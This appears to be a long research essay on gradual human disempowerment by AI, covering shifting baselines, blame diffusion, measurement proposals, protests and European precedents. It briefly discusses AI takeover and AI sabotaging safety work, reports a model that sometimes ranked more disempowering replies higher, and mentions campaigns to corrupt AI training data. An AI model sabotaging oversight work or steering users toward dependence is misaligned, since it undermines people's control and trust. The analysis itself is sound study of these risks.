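An official who remembers when her office decided every benefits claim without AI will be alarmed if it can now decide only a tenth of them that way. A colleague who joined last year may think a tenth is normal, because their baseline is more recent. If control declines slowly enough, people's baselines can decline with it, and no single year will look much worse than the ones they remember.

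In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem among fisheries scientists. Each generation measured losses from the fish stocks at the start of its own careers, so the next generation took the smaller stocks it started with as normal. If stocks fall by 40 percent during each of three successive careers, each generation reports a loss of 40 percent, but 78 percent of the fish are gone by the end.

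Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. It can happen even while witnesses to the past are still alive. In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers knew that large species had once been common.

An aggrandizer can also benefit from people getting used to a slow loss of control. A Turkish voter who was ten when Erdoğan's party first won in 2002 has no adult memory of the system before it. But an aggrandizer's opponents can point to the laws he amended and the judges he dismissed, while a ministry that automates its work leaves mostly purchase orders as evidence of the change.

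### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Baselines can also move within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets from the United States to measure how often people in each county remarked on the weather each week. They compared each week's temperature with the 1980s average for that county and time of year, then checked whether unusual temperatures drew less comment in counties that had recently experienced similar ones.

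People at first commented more than usual on unusual cold at cold times of year, but the extra comment disappeared once their county had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years. Comment on unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

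Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and the effect was still there after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy. So if complaints about automated benefits offices stop after a few years, that won't prove claimants have come to like them.

The tweets cover less than three years, from March 2014 to November 2016, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different weather histories rather than following the same people as they got used to the cold. Tweeting about the weather is mostly small talk, and someone can stop mentioning the heat but still vote for a party that promises to address it.

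But people's standards don't always relax. In the first of seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, in effect applying a stricter standard for purple.

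Warning the students about the change didn't stop this, and neither did telling them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent. The same thing happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were ethical. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to see their own success, because they start to count milder cases.

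If serious AI errors became rare, the public might start to object to small ones, which could keep people alert to AI's mistakes. But a system that makes fewer mistakes can still take over more decisions, so people could become stricter about errors while losing control.

Cases in which people hand a decision to AI would become more common, so another of the experiments is more relevant. When the share of blue dots rose from 6 percent to 50 percent, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If people judge "losing control" in the same way, they will stop applying the term to mild cases as those cases multiply. An experiment in which 22 students judged coloured dots is weak evidence for this, but the result is consistent with the shifting baseline.

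The effect of rarity isn't settled either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An official who checks AI decisions for occasional errors is doing something closer to searching than to naming colours, so as the system improved, she might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Why speed matters

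A moving baseline could hide a large loss of control. Suppose people's control over an institution starts at 100. Each year they compare it with the average of the previous five years, and they react if it is at least 15 points below that average.

| Year | Control, falling 4 a year | Gap people see | Control, falling 6 a year | Gap people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 94 | 6 |
| 2 | 92 | 7.2 | 88 | 10.8 |
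| 3 | 88 | 9.6 | 82 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 84 | 11.2 | 76 | 16.8 (people react) |
| 5 | 80 | 12 | – | – |
| 15 | 40 | 12 | – | – |

When control falls by 4 points a year, the gap reaches 12 in the fifth year and stays there, so people never have a reason to react, even after losing 60 points in fifteen years. A decline of 6 points a year does less damage because people notice it and react in the fourth year, after losing only 24 points.

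How far back people remember also matters. If they compared the present with the average of the previous ten years, they would react to the slower decline in its fifth year. If they compared it with the original level of 100, they would react in the fourth year, when control falls to 84.

An aggrandizer who understood this would keep to 4 points a year. If he went too fast, he could pause and let the baseline catch up. After three years at 6 points a year, two years without further decline would halve the gap, from 14.4 to 7.2. Nobody sets the pace for competing firms and agencies, so their rivalry could push the decline to 6 points a year and alert the public.

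A very fast decline brings a different danger, because stopping it takes time. Suppose that people need three years to stop the decline after they notice it. At 6 points a year, they notice when control is at 76 and stop the decline at 58. At 20 points a year, they notice in the first year, but only 20 points are left when they stop the decline. On these assumptions, the most dangerous speeds are the very slow ones, which people never notice, and the very fast ones, which they can't stop in time. Nobody knows how fast AI would reduce people's control, and the speed could differ between, say, a tax office and the news.

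### Voters who feared worse

Expectations about the future can move a baseline too. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato model a leader who gains support by attacking democracy and then partly backing down. This works because most voters in the model dislike such attacks.

One example is Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister in 2018 and 2019. He opened investigations into judges who had ruled against him, threatened to remove a critical journalist's police protection, and fought the president over the choice of finance minister. The rulings stood, the journalist kept his protection, and a less controversial minister took the job. Support for Salvini's party nearly doubled in little over a year.

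In the model, a voter's judgement of the leader is

*u* + *η*(*u* − *r*)

where *u* is what she actually gets from him, *r* is what she expected after his first challenge, and *η* is how heavily relief or disappointment weighs with her.

Suppose a full attack on the courts would do her 10 units of harm and a limited one would do 2. Once the leader has made his threat, she thinks each is equally likely, so she expects 6 units of harm. If he then settles for the limited attack, she suffers 2, which is 4 less than she expected. With *η* at 1, her judgement of him is −2 + 4, or plus 2. It would have been zero if he had left the courts alone from the start, so he has become more popular with her even though he harmed her.

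If he goes ahead with the full attack, her judgement falls to −10 − 4 = −14, so the strategy hurts a leader who doesn't back down. The threat must also be believable. In this example, backing down helps him only if she thinks the chance of a full attack is more than one in four. Grillo and Prato therefore expect such challenges mainly where voters are unsure what a leader wants, for instance because his party has no clear programme.

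An experiment casts doubt on how well it works to start with a serious violation and then ease off. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor who shared their party and policy views, then showed them his actions in office one at a time. After each action, respondents could vote to remove him. They removed governors sooner when the violations went from severe to mild than when the same violations went from mild to severe. Apparently, a serious first violation made respondents suspicious more than the milder ones that followed made them grateful.

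The experiment doesn't rule out the model, because Yeung's governors kept committing violations, while Salvini's threats mostly came to nothing. The finding that governors were best protected when their violations increased in severity is more relevant to AI. Governments tend to automate simple tasks first and important decisions later, so automation would follow the same order even if nobody planned it. But most respondents eventually voted to remove the governor. They had only one person to judge, and they read about all his actions in one sitting, so they didn't have years to forget them.

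Forecasts about AI might lower expectations the way a leader's threat does, even if nobody intends them to. An accountant who has read for years that AI will take her job may feel relieved if she keeps it and loses only the authority to overrule the software. Without the forecasts, she might have complained about losing that authority.

### What people notice about AI so far

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence of how people react when they hand decisions to an AI system themselves. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

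They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, let the chatbot make moral judgements for the user, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe case, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. But if 800 million people each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 went badly, that would be 400,000 bad conversations a week.

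Some users asked an AI to write their romantic messages in full and tell them when to send them, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one said of such a message that "it wasn't me". But users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Approval ratings would therefore be a poor warning sign, since people may like an exchange at the time and object to it only later, if at all.

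Among conversations on which users chose to give feedback, the share of moderate and severe cases also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't claim to know why. Users may have come to trust the chatbot more, or the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The trend also describes only what people do with a chatbot, so it can't show whether they have stopped noticing a loss of control.

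Surveys suggest that people have become more worried about AI, which we would not expect if they were simply getting used to it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, when chatbots became widely known, and was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

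The jump fits the example above, because a sudden change is easier to notice than a gradual one. It is harder to interpret why concern stayed level in the two years after 2023, when AI became much more capable and more widely used. People may have got used to AI, or their experience with it may have reassured them, or nearly everyone inclined to worry may have been worried already. Answers to the question can't distinguish between these explanations, because each respondent decides what to compare the present with. The question also isn't about control. A person can be concerned about AI because of fraud or electricity prices and have no view on whether officials still make their own decisions.

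### Whether a slow loss leaves time to respond

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sees slowness as a reason for hope. People may recognise an AI takeover or a coup only when it is too late, and whoever is behind it will resist efforts to stop it. He argues that a gradual loss gives people time to understand it as it happens, so they will respond far better than they could today. They could also use powerful AI to help. If everyone were losing out, everyone would have a strong reason to fix the problem. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

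A slower loss of control leaves people more time to respond, but the extra time helps only if something prompts them to use it. Suppose people in the earlier example can reverse the decline only while their control is at least 50. They have twelve years to act if it falls by 4 points a year, and eight if it falls by 6. With a five-year memory, they react to the faster decline after four years, but they don't react to the slower one within the twelve years they have.

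The incentive to respond also depends on what people think they have lost. Someone who can no longer afford food needs no baseline to know that something is wrong. Davidson's argument therefore works well for absolute disempowerment, but less well for relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence. A generation that grew up with ministers who always followed the system's advice might not see that as a problem.

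AI could help people remember how decisions used to be made. An assistant with access to old records could tell a citizen how many claims officials decided in 2020, how often they overruled a recommendation, and how that compares with today. This helps only if people want to hear it. In Davidson's sketch of how everyone might lose power, most people prefer assistants that play down the danger. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* slightly support that part of his sketch. The paper also found that even an AI model given Anthropic-style training to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes ranked the more disempowering reply higher.

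Davidson doubts that AI with moderate flaws like these would last. He expects vast numbers of AI systems to work on the problem, much faster than people can. If they were trustworthy enough to make progress, their successors would be even better. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an AI takeover rather than a gradual loss. He allows for a middle case, in which AI isn't seeking power but people don't choose to make it truthful. Better technology wouldn't help much then, because the problem would be what people wanted from AI.

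Even if Davidson is right that most of the work can wait, researchers need to record the baseline now. A researcher in 2040 could still invent a better way to regulate automated ministries, but she couldn't find out how many officials in 2026 were able to decide a case unaided if nobody had recorded it.

### Keeping the baseline still

Researchers who measure democracy already disagree about whether their standards have moved. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert ratings, including V-Dem's, did show one. Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, but they couldn't rule out that leaders had turned to subtler methods that only an expert would recognise.

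Researchers at V-Dem replied that the supposedly objective facts cover only part of democracy and also involve judgement. They saw little evidence that growing pessimism among experts explained the decline. In a 2024 review of the field, Grillo and colleagues still called it an open question whether moves towards democracy had become rarer than backsliding.

The experiment with the dots suggests that if coups and crude fraud became rarer, experts might start to mark countries down for milder abuses. Pauly's fisheries scientists made the opposite mistake, accepting as normal what their predecessors would have called a collapse. Either shift in standards would spoil a measure of how much control people have lost to AI.

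V-Dem asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries so that it can adjust for differences in how harshly they rate. Researchers could use the same idea to track how a standard changes over time. Every year they could ask a panel of officials to rate, from 1 to 10, how worrying it is that staff in an imaginary office accept 95 of every 100 AI recommendations. Because the description would stay the same, a fall in the average answer from 8 to 6 over five years would mean that the panel's standard had changed.

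Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each part of society that they discuss.

| Area | What they would track | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital | The income from AI mostly appears in the accounts as profit for a company's owners |
| Economy | The share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Managers may approve decisions they had no real part in |
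| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI mostly creates | People and AI often produce things together |
| State | How complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can follow them | Laws were growing more complex before AI |
| State | Whether elections, courts and other checks still change what the government does | A government may rarely face a serious test |

The last of these comes closest to what matters, and existing indices of democracy could easily miss it. A government could replace most of its officials and soldiers with AI and still hold fair elections, leave judges alone and obey every ruling. An expert asked whether that government packs courts, harasses journalists or ignores judgments would answer no each time. Incumbents would also lose elections as often as before, which is the kind of fact Little and Meng prefer, so both sides of their dispute could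 conclude that democracy was healthy.

Citizens in that country would still have lost much of their leverage. An index limited to attacks on institutions would record the first time the government ignored a ruling, but not the years in which it gradually became safe to do so. V-Dem's ratings of how institutions work in practice might capture part of that change.

To detect the loss earlier, researchers would have to measure what a government still needs from people. Public accounts already contain much of this information, such as the share of revenue that comes from taxes on work and the number of officials and soldiers on the payroll. A fall in these figures wouldn't prove that a government had become less responsive, because the evidence from oil states is conflicting, but it would show researchers when to start looking closely.

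How researchers present such figures affects how seriously people take them. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 Americans eighty years of records from an invented town. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures, and others saw whether the local lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. In a similar experiment with five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

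In a further experiment, 73 percent of people who saw the lake data thought the record contained a sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Neither record contained one. Liu and colleagues report these findings in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) and recommend defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. The annual test of whether officials can still decide cases without AI would give a yes-or-no result of this kind.

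A yes-or-no record would be more striking than a graph of falling staff numbers, partly because it suggests a sudden change that never happened. Officials who published only the record could fairly be accused of exaggerating, so they would do better to publish both. The effect might also fade. Participants saw all eighty years at once, whereas citizens would get one result a year and might be as used to "no" by the sixth year as people in cold counties were to the cold.

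A fixed measure can also hold people to a standard they had good reason to abandon. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and doesn't count this as disempowerment. A tax office could likewise let its staff forget how to do long division, but letting them forget how to tell whether a taxpayer was right to appeal would be harder to excuse. An index that weighted both skills equally would fall by the same amount in each case, so its designers would have to decide at the start which skills people need to question a system's decisions.

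## Whom people blame when no one is in charge

People who notice a loss still have to decide whom to blame for it. In Russia in the 1990s, many employers went months without paying their workers. *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (Javeline 2003) reports that, at the peak, unpaid wages came to about $10 billion and the delays affected some 70 percent of the workforce. The loss was easy to see, since everyone knew what they had earned and whether it had arrived, but few people protested.

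According to a review of her book, *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2004), she argues that workers could not organise against any particular person or institution because they could not agree on who was to blame. A miner might have blamed the mine's director, the regional governor, the customers who had not paid for their coal, or President Yeltsin.

Suppose 1,000 unpaid workers are each willing to protest against whoever they blame, and a protest needs 400 people to have any effect. If they all blame the director, 1,000 people turn up at his office. If they split evenly over which of four culprits to blame, each protest draws 250 people and none has any effect, although just as many people are angry.

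Javeline tested the idea in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (2003), using a survey of 2,026 adults across Russia in 1998, at the height of the crisis. People who named specific culprits, or specific people who could solve the problem, protested more than those who did not. Organisers had more effect on people whose blame was vague, perhaps because organisers could tell them whom to hold responsible. One survey can't show whether the blame or the protest came first, since people may also learn whom to blame by protesting.

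The finding about problem-solvers suggests that protesters need someone to direct their demands at more than they need someone to blame for the problem. That is encouraging for people who want to resist gradual disempowerment, because a government can fix a problem it didn't cause. But the Russian workers were owed a specific amount by a specific date, and a claims handler who loses her job to AI has no such debt to collect. She could blame any of several contributors: her manager, the rival insurer that automated first, the company that built the AI, the customers who chose the cheapest policy, or a government that taxes wages more heavily than software.

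### How bad luck becomes someone's fault

Hardship becomes a political issue when people stop seeing it as fate and start seeing it as something that human action caused and could change. *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Stone 2022, first published in 1989) describes politics as partly a contest over which explanation of a problem people accept. Stone sorts these explanations, or causal stories, into four types, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises. Each type could describe an insurer's lay-offs.

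| Causal story | What it claims | How someone might explain the lay-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody is at fault | Technology advanced, and the jobs went with it |
| Intentional | Someone knowingly caused the harm | Managers automated the work to break the union |
| Mechanical | People or machines carried out someone else's will | Staff followed the system's recommendation on how many people to keep |
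| Inadvertent | Someone acted on purpose but did not mean this result | Managers wanted lower costs and gave no thought to the workers' bargaining power |

People who want change try to persuade the public to reject the accidental story, while the people they accuse defend it, sometimes by blaming machines. In 2018, human error led Hawaii's authorities to send residents a false warning of a missile attack, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. An agency that automates most of its work will be able to use this kind of excuse much more often.

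Employers can blame AI for lay-offs it didn't cause. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers attributed to AI, under 5 percent of all the cuts they announced. Some of these companies may have overhired earlier and preferred to blame technology. Jedlička argues that the true cause of a lay-off matters less politically than whom the public blames. If so, employers who blame AI may make lay-offs seem inevitable or direct workers' anger at AI companies.

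Stone's inadvertent story also covers carelessness and neglect, and neglect probably describes gradual disempowerment best. Nobody intends the loss of control, but people have published warnings about it, so officials can't easily claim they couldn't have known. Blame would still be hard to assign, because many people would have neglected the problem in small ways, including some of those looking for someone to blame.

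### When everyone had a hand in it

So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats its careless and careful members alike.

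Thompson thinks individuals escape blame too easily. On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their action helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often reply that someone else would have done the same. Thompson points out that if this excuse worked for one of them, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else done enough to bring it about.

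This works well when ten managers would each have approved the same purchase, but less well when the public loses influence that no single purchase could have taken away. An insurer that says its rivals would have automated anyway is often right, and its own lay-offs barely affect how much citizens as a whole can influence the state.

Thompson's suggestion to describe the harm more specifically is more useful here. It may be impossible to say who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody in particular would have caused society to lose control of its institutions, but the head of a benefits agency could be responsible for not keeping any staff who knew how to decide an appeal.

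Thompson concedes that the harm often exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong, even after blame is shared out in this way. He therefore proposes making specific people responsible in advance for monitoring how an organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster. A legislature could give a named official the duty of ensuring that a ministry could still make its decisions without AI.

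Such overseers need to be independent and well informed, and Thompson warns that these requirements can conflict. The people who best understand a ministry's AI systems may have worked for the company that sold them. Overseers would also need enough authority to stop a purchase, because without it they would mainly be convenient people to fire when something goes wrong.

Investigators also find it difficult to decide whether to name individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame anyone personally. One of its leaders later said that if the report had criticised Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser at the time, newspapers would have written about nothing else. Thompson thinks this omission did serious harm, because an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials. But the commissioner's worry was reasonable,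 since one famous name can draw attention away from the faults that would remain after that person left.

### Responsibility without guilt

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) proposed an alternative that doesn't require a culprit, using the clothing industry as an example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, through layers of importers and contractors. The workers who sewed the clothes often received less than 6 percent of the retail price, or under $3 for a $50 jacket. Factory owners who paid low wages could say, often truthfully, that competitors would undercut them if they paid more.

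Young calls this a structural injustice. It occurs when many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and their combined actions expose large groups to domination or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain power or wealth. Most of this definition fits gradual disempowerment. But it requires someone to gain, so it applies more easily to power concentration than to an outcome in which all people lose control.

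The familiar way to assign responsibility is to find whoever caused a harm and hold them liable for it. Young calls this the liability model. It treats the harm as a departure from normal, acceptable conditions. She still applies it to managers who beat workers or break labour laws. For structural injustice she adds a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the injustice shares a responsibility to change the rules and habits that produce it. They have to act with others to do this, but they don't have to feel guilty or pay compensation for the past.

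On this view, the insurer's managers and customers, the AI's developers, and the officials who rely on its summaries all share responsibility for what automation does to people's influence, but not equally. Young would ask more of those who have more power over the process, benefit more from it, have a stronger interest in changing it, or can more easily act together. A developer would therefore have to do much more than a policyholder who saved $20 a year.

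Young's model describes the situation well, but it may move few people to act. In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Ferracioli argue that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed large companies such as Nike, an approach Young thought insufficient. Blaming a company whose shoes they were wearing gave shoppers a reason to think they were taking part in something wrong, rather than excusing them. They also suggest that severe poverty gets less attention than sweatshops partly because it is harder to attribute to anyone in particular.

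They also object that a model focused on the future gives people little reason to act now. Under such a model, a minister who lets her department lose everyone who can check its AI systems would owe no more in twenty years than a colleague who had tried to prevent it. Young could answer that the minister would still have failed in a duty, but this would bring back much of the blame that Young's model was meant to do without.

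In their last criticism, Barry and Ferracioli argue that many of Young's structural injustices result largely from bad choices by political leaders, who decide, for example, how much to spend on housing. Governments also decide how to tax wages and software, how many skilled staff to keep, and which decisions must involve a person. Citizens could hold them to account for those choices without proving that anyone planned to disempower the public.

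### Blaming trade for what machines did

People who lose out from automation may not blame it. Nicole Wu (2022), in *Misattributed Blame?*, used a national survey from the 2016 American election to compare workers more and less exposed to automation. The more exposed workers were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of those views. Diana Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, examined how Americans blame trade for factory job losses that economists attribute mostly to automation.

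They are partly right to blame trade. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 million or more US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Wu's comparison also can't prove what worried her respondents, because some jobs that are easy to automate are also easy to move abroad. But a foreign competitor is easier to blame than a gradual change in how factories work, and politicians had been blaming foreign competitors for years.

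Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) tested whether correcting people's beliefs would redirect their anger. In three survey experiments, she told American workers how automation was already affecting jobs and how it was likely to affect them in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

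Anil Menon and Zhang returned to the subject after chatbots became widely known. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, they told some Americans that very capable AI might arrive within a few years and others that it might not arrive for decades. Their results were similar. Shorter timelines did little to change support for policies such as retraining or a basic income.

These experiments count against the idea that people will mobilise once they understand what is happening. They don't test what happens when someone also tells people whom to hold responsible. Zhang gave respondents information about a cause but accused nobody, and Javeline's results suggest that accusing someone could make a large difference. A short text in a survey also influences people much less than losing a job or hearing a politician spend a year accusing someone in speeches.

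### Giving a diffuse harm a face

Activists have sometimes found an opponent to blame where there seemed to be none. Millions of people chose to smoke, and for decades cigarette companies presented the resulting illness as a matter of personal choice. Their internal documents then showed that they had known about the danger and hidden it, so people could blame the illness on deliberate deception rather than accident. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing.

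Climate campaigners have tried something similar. Richard Heede (2014) traced 63 percent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to the products of 90 fossil fuel and cement producers. Customers burned most of the fuel, but his list let campaigners name 90 producers rather than several billion customers. It is harder to say what this achieved, since global emissions kept rising for years afterwards.

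AI already has well-known companies and executives whom campaigners could cast as antagonists, whether or not they deserve it. Unlike the tobacco companies, several of them have warned in public that their own products are dangerous. Campaigners therefore don't need leaked documents to show that they knew, but it is also harder to accuse them of a cover-up.

AI also depends on data centres, and these have drawn the most effective opposition so far. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, including $18 billion blocked outright. It put the blocked or delayed total for the next three months at $98 billion. The energy and climate news site Heatmap found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four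 times as many as in 2024.

Most of the residents' stated objections concern electricity bills, water, noise and land. A company could meet many of them by paying for its own power, using less water or building elsewhere, without affecting how many decisions an insurer or a ministry hands to AI. But the objections may understate people's wider worries. A planning hearing is one of the few places where a citizen can vote down or delay anything to do with AI, and councils can refuse a permit over noise but not over the risk that officials lose the ability to make decisions.

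Labour disputes come closer to the question of control. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules that bar studios from requiring them to use AI or crediting it as an author. American video game performers struck for almost eleven months, starting in July 2024. Their 2025 contract requires companies to get their consent before creating digital copies of them. Both unions fought over pay, but they also won limits on who makes certain decisions. These are fairly small groups with scarce skills, and they won because the studios still needed them.

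Some protesters do object to the loss of control itself. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build AI more capable than people. Jedlička also mentions collective attempts in 2026 to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Far fewer people joined these actions than protested against data centres. The participants also seem to have worried mainly about a sudden catastrophe from very powerful AI, which developers could try to prevent while insurers continued to automate.

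So far, the best-supported protests have mostly been about local harms, while those most directly about control have had little support. The two could still merge, because people who meet to oppose a data centre gain contacts, experience and an opponent, and an organiser could later ask them to support a rule on which public decisions must involve a person.

### Jedlička's case for conflict

Jedlička makes the fullest argument that such movements will grow. He doubts that a society would lose control without serious opposition, and objects that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Disruptive new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early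 1830s.

He expects AI to divide societies into hostile blocs. People whose living depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, could join its owners in defending it. People who have lost their jobs or their independence could form a movement against it, and each bloc would partly define itself by opposing the other. The losers would include highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also draws on reactance theory, a psychological theory which holds that people who feel a valued freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it.

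Expecting very advanced AI could set this off before the technology exists. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", the point at which people's response to what they expect becomes strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. Forecasting disempowerment could then prevent it. But people who hear that it is inevitable may decide that resistance is pointless.

Jedlička also argues that AI won't spread evenly. Europe has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers, China's government keeps tight control over the technology, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. This is a good objection to scenarios where every country loses control in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that countries that hold back would fall behind those that don't. But if a large market did well with slower adoption, other countries would see that they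 had a choice.

Jedlička concedes several points to defenders of the disempowerment hypothesis. He accepts that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He allows that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before any unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies have corrected themselves before but may not do so when they face something cleverer than people.

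Jedlička's historical examples also come from a time when employers and governments still needed people. His argument is therefore stronger for the next few years, when strikes still cost employers money, than for the later stages that worry Kulveit and colleagues most. But those later stages might never arrive if people win lasting rules while they still have leverage.

Conflict could even speed up automation. Suppose an AI system would cost an insurer $1 million a year more than its staff, so the insurer doesn't buy it. If the staff then strike every year, and each strike costs the insurer $1.5 million, replacing them with the system would save $500,000 a year. The strikes would prevent automation only if they won a contract that forbids it, as the writers' strike did in part. Rival political blocs, including the one that wanted less AI, might also adopt it to campaign against each other.

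Defenders still have reason to take the historical record seriously. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose work Jedlička cites, judged the Swing Riots more effective than other machine-breaking because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more unrest where farmers had adopted the machines. But the labourers had an unusually clear target, a machine in a particular barn that belonged to a farmer they knew, and someone who loses influence to software in a distant data centre has no such target.

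### A target that isn't the cause

People may blame the easiest target rather than the one that matters. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge data centre, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design that used less water. The residents won a real concession on water, but an office in Tucson could have gone on automating its work whatever the council decided, because the software can run in another state.

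Young noticed the same difficulty with sweatshops. Activists rarely asked for a factory to close, because for each one that shut, two more were likely to open elsewhere. AI companies could be similarly replaceable. If five developers each supply a fifth of the systems that insurers use, and public anger forces one to close, the other four can take over its customers, so the share of claims decided by people rather than AI would hardly change.

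Blaming one company can help if campaigners use their anger at it to win a rule for all of them. The tobacco settlement restricted marketing by the largest companies, so a smoker who switched between their brands was still buying from a company bound by those limits. The equivalent for automation would have to bind all five developers, or the insurers. It would also need supporters who stayed involved after the company they disliked most had apologised or gone out of business.

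That may be the hardest part, because defeating an opponent looks like success. Suppose a campaign forces a developer's founders to resign. The protesters would have good reason to celebrate, but the insurer would still renew its contract with the new management.

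## Two cases of democratic control lost without a usurper

If people resist only when they can find someone to blame, a loss of control that nobody planned should meet little opposition. Two changes in Europe since the 1950s offer a partial test. Citizens and political parties in Western Europe slowly withdrew from each other, and national governments transferred many of their powers to what is now the European Union. No elected leader caused either change by weakening the checks on their own power.

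### Parties that could manage without members

The political scientist Peter Mair gave the best-known account of the withdrawal. In *Ruling the Void* (2013), he argues that citizens kept their votes but had less and less say in what governments did. He thought indifference mattered more than distrust, because many people no longer believed that politicians had much effect on their lives. Mair published the core of his argument in 2006 and died in 2011, before finishing the book. An editor assembled it from draft chapters and papers, according to Tribune's *How the Centre Killed Democracy* (2024).

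For much of the twentieth century, mass parties had close ties to trade unions, churches and social clubs, and relied on their members for money and work. From the 1960s they increasingly sought votes outside their own communities, and the differences between them shrank. States began to fund parties directly. Party leaders came to treat a place in government as an end in itself, and often listened more to focus groups than to conference delegates.

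Public money reduces what a party loses by neglecting its members. A party that gets 80 percent of its income from the state and the rest from dues loses only 10 percent of its income if half its members leave. This is a small version of the loss of implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI, except that here public money and professional marketing replace the members.

Mair blamed both voters and politicians. As voters became less loyal and harder to predict, politicians looked for security in public office and state funding. This made politics seem even more like something politicians did without the public, so more citizens lost interest. Nobody had to intend this, although politicians gained more freedom to pursue their own interests.

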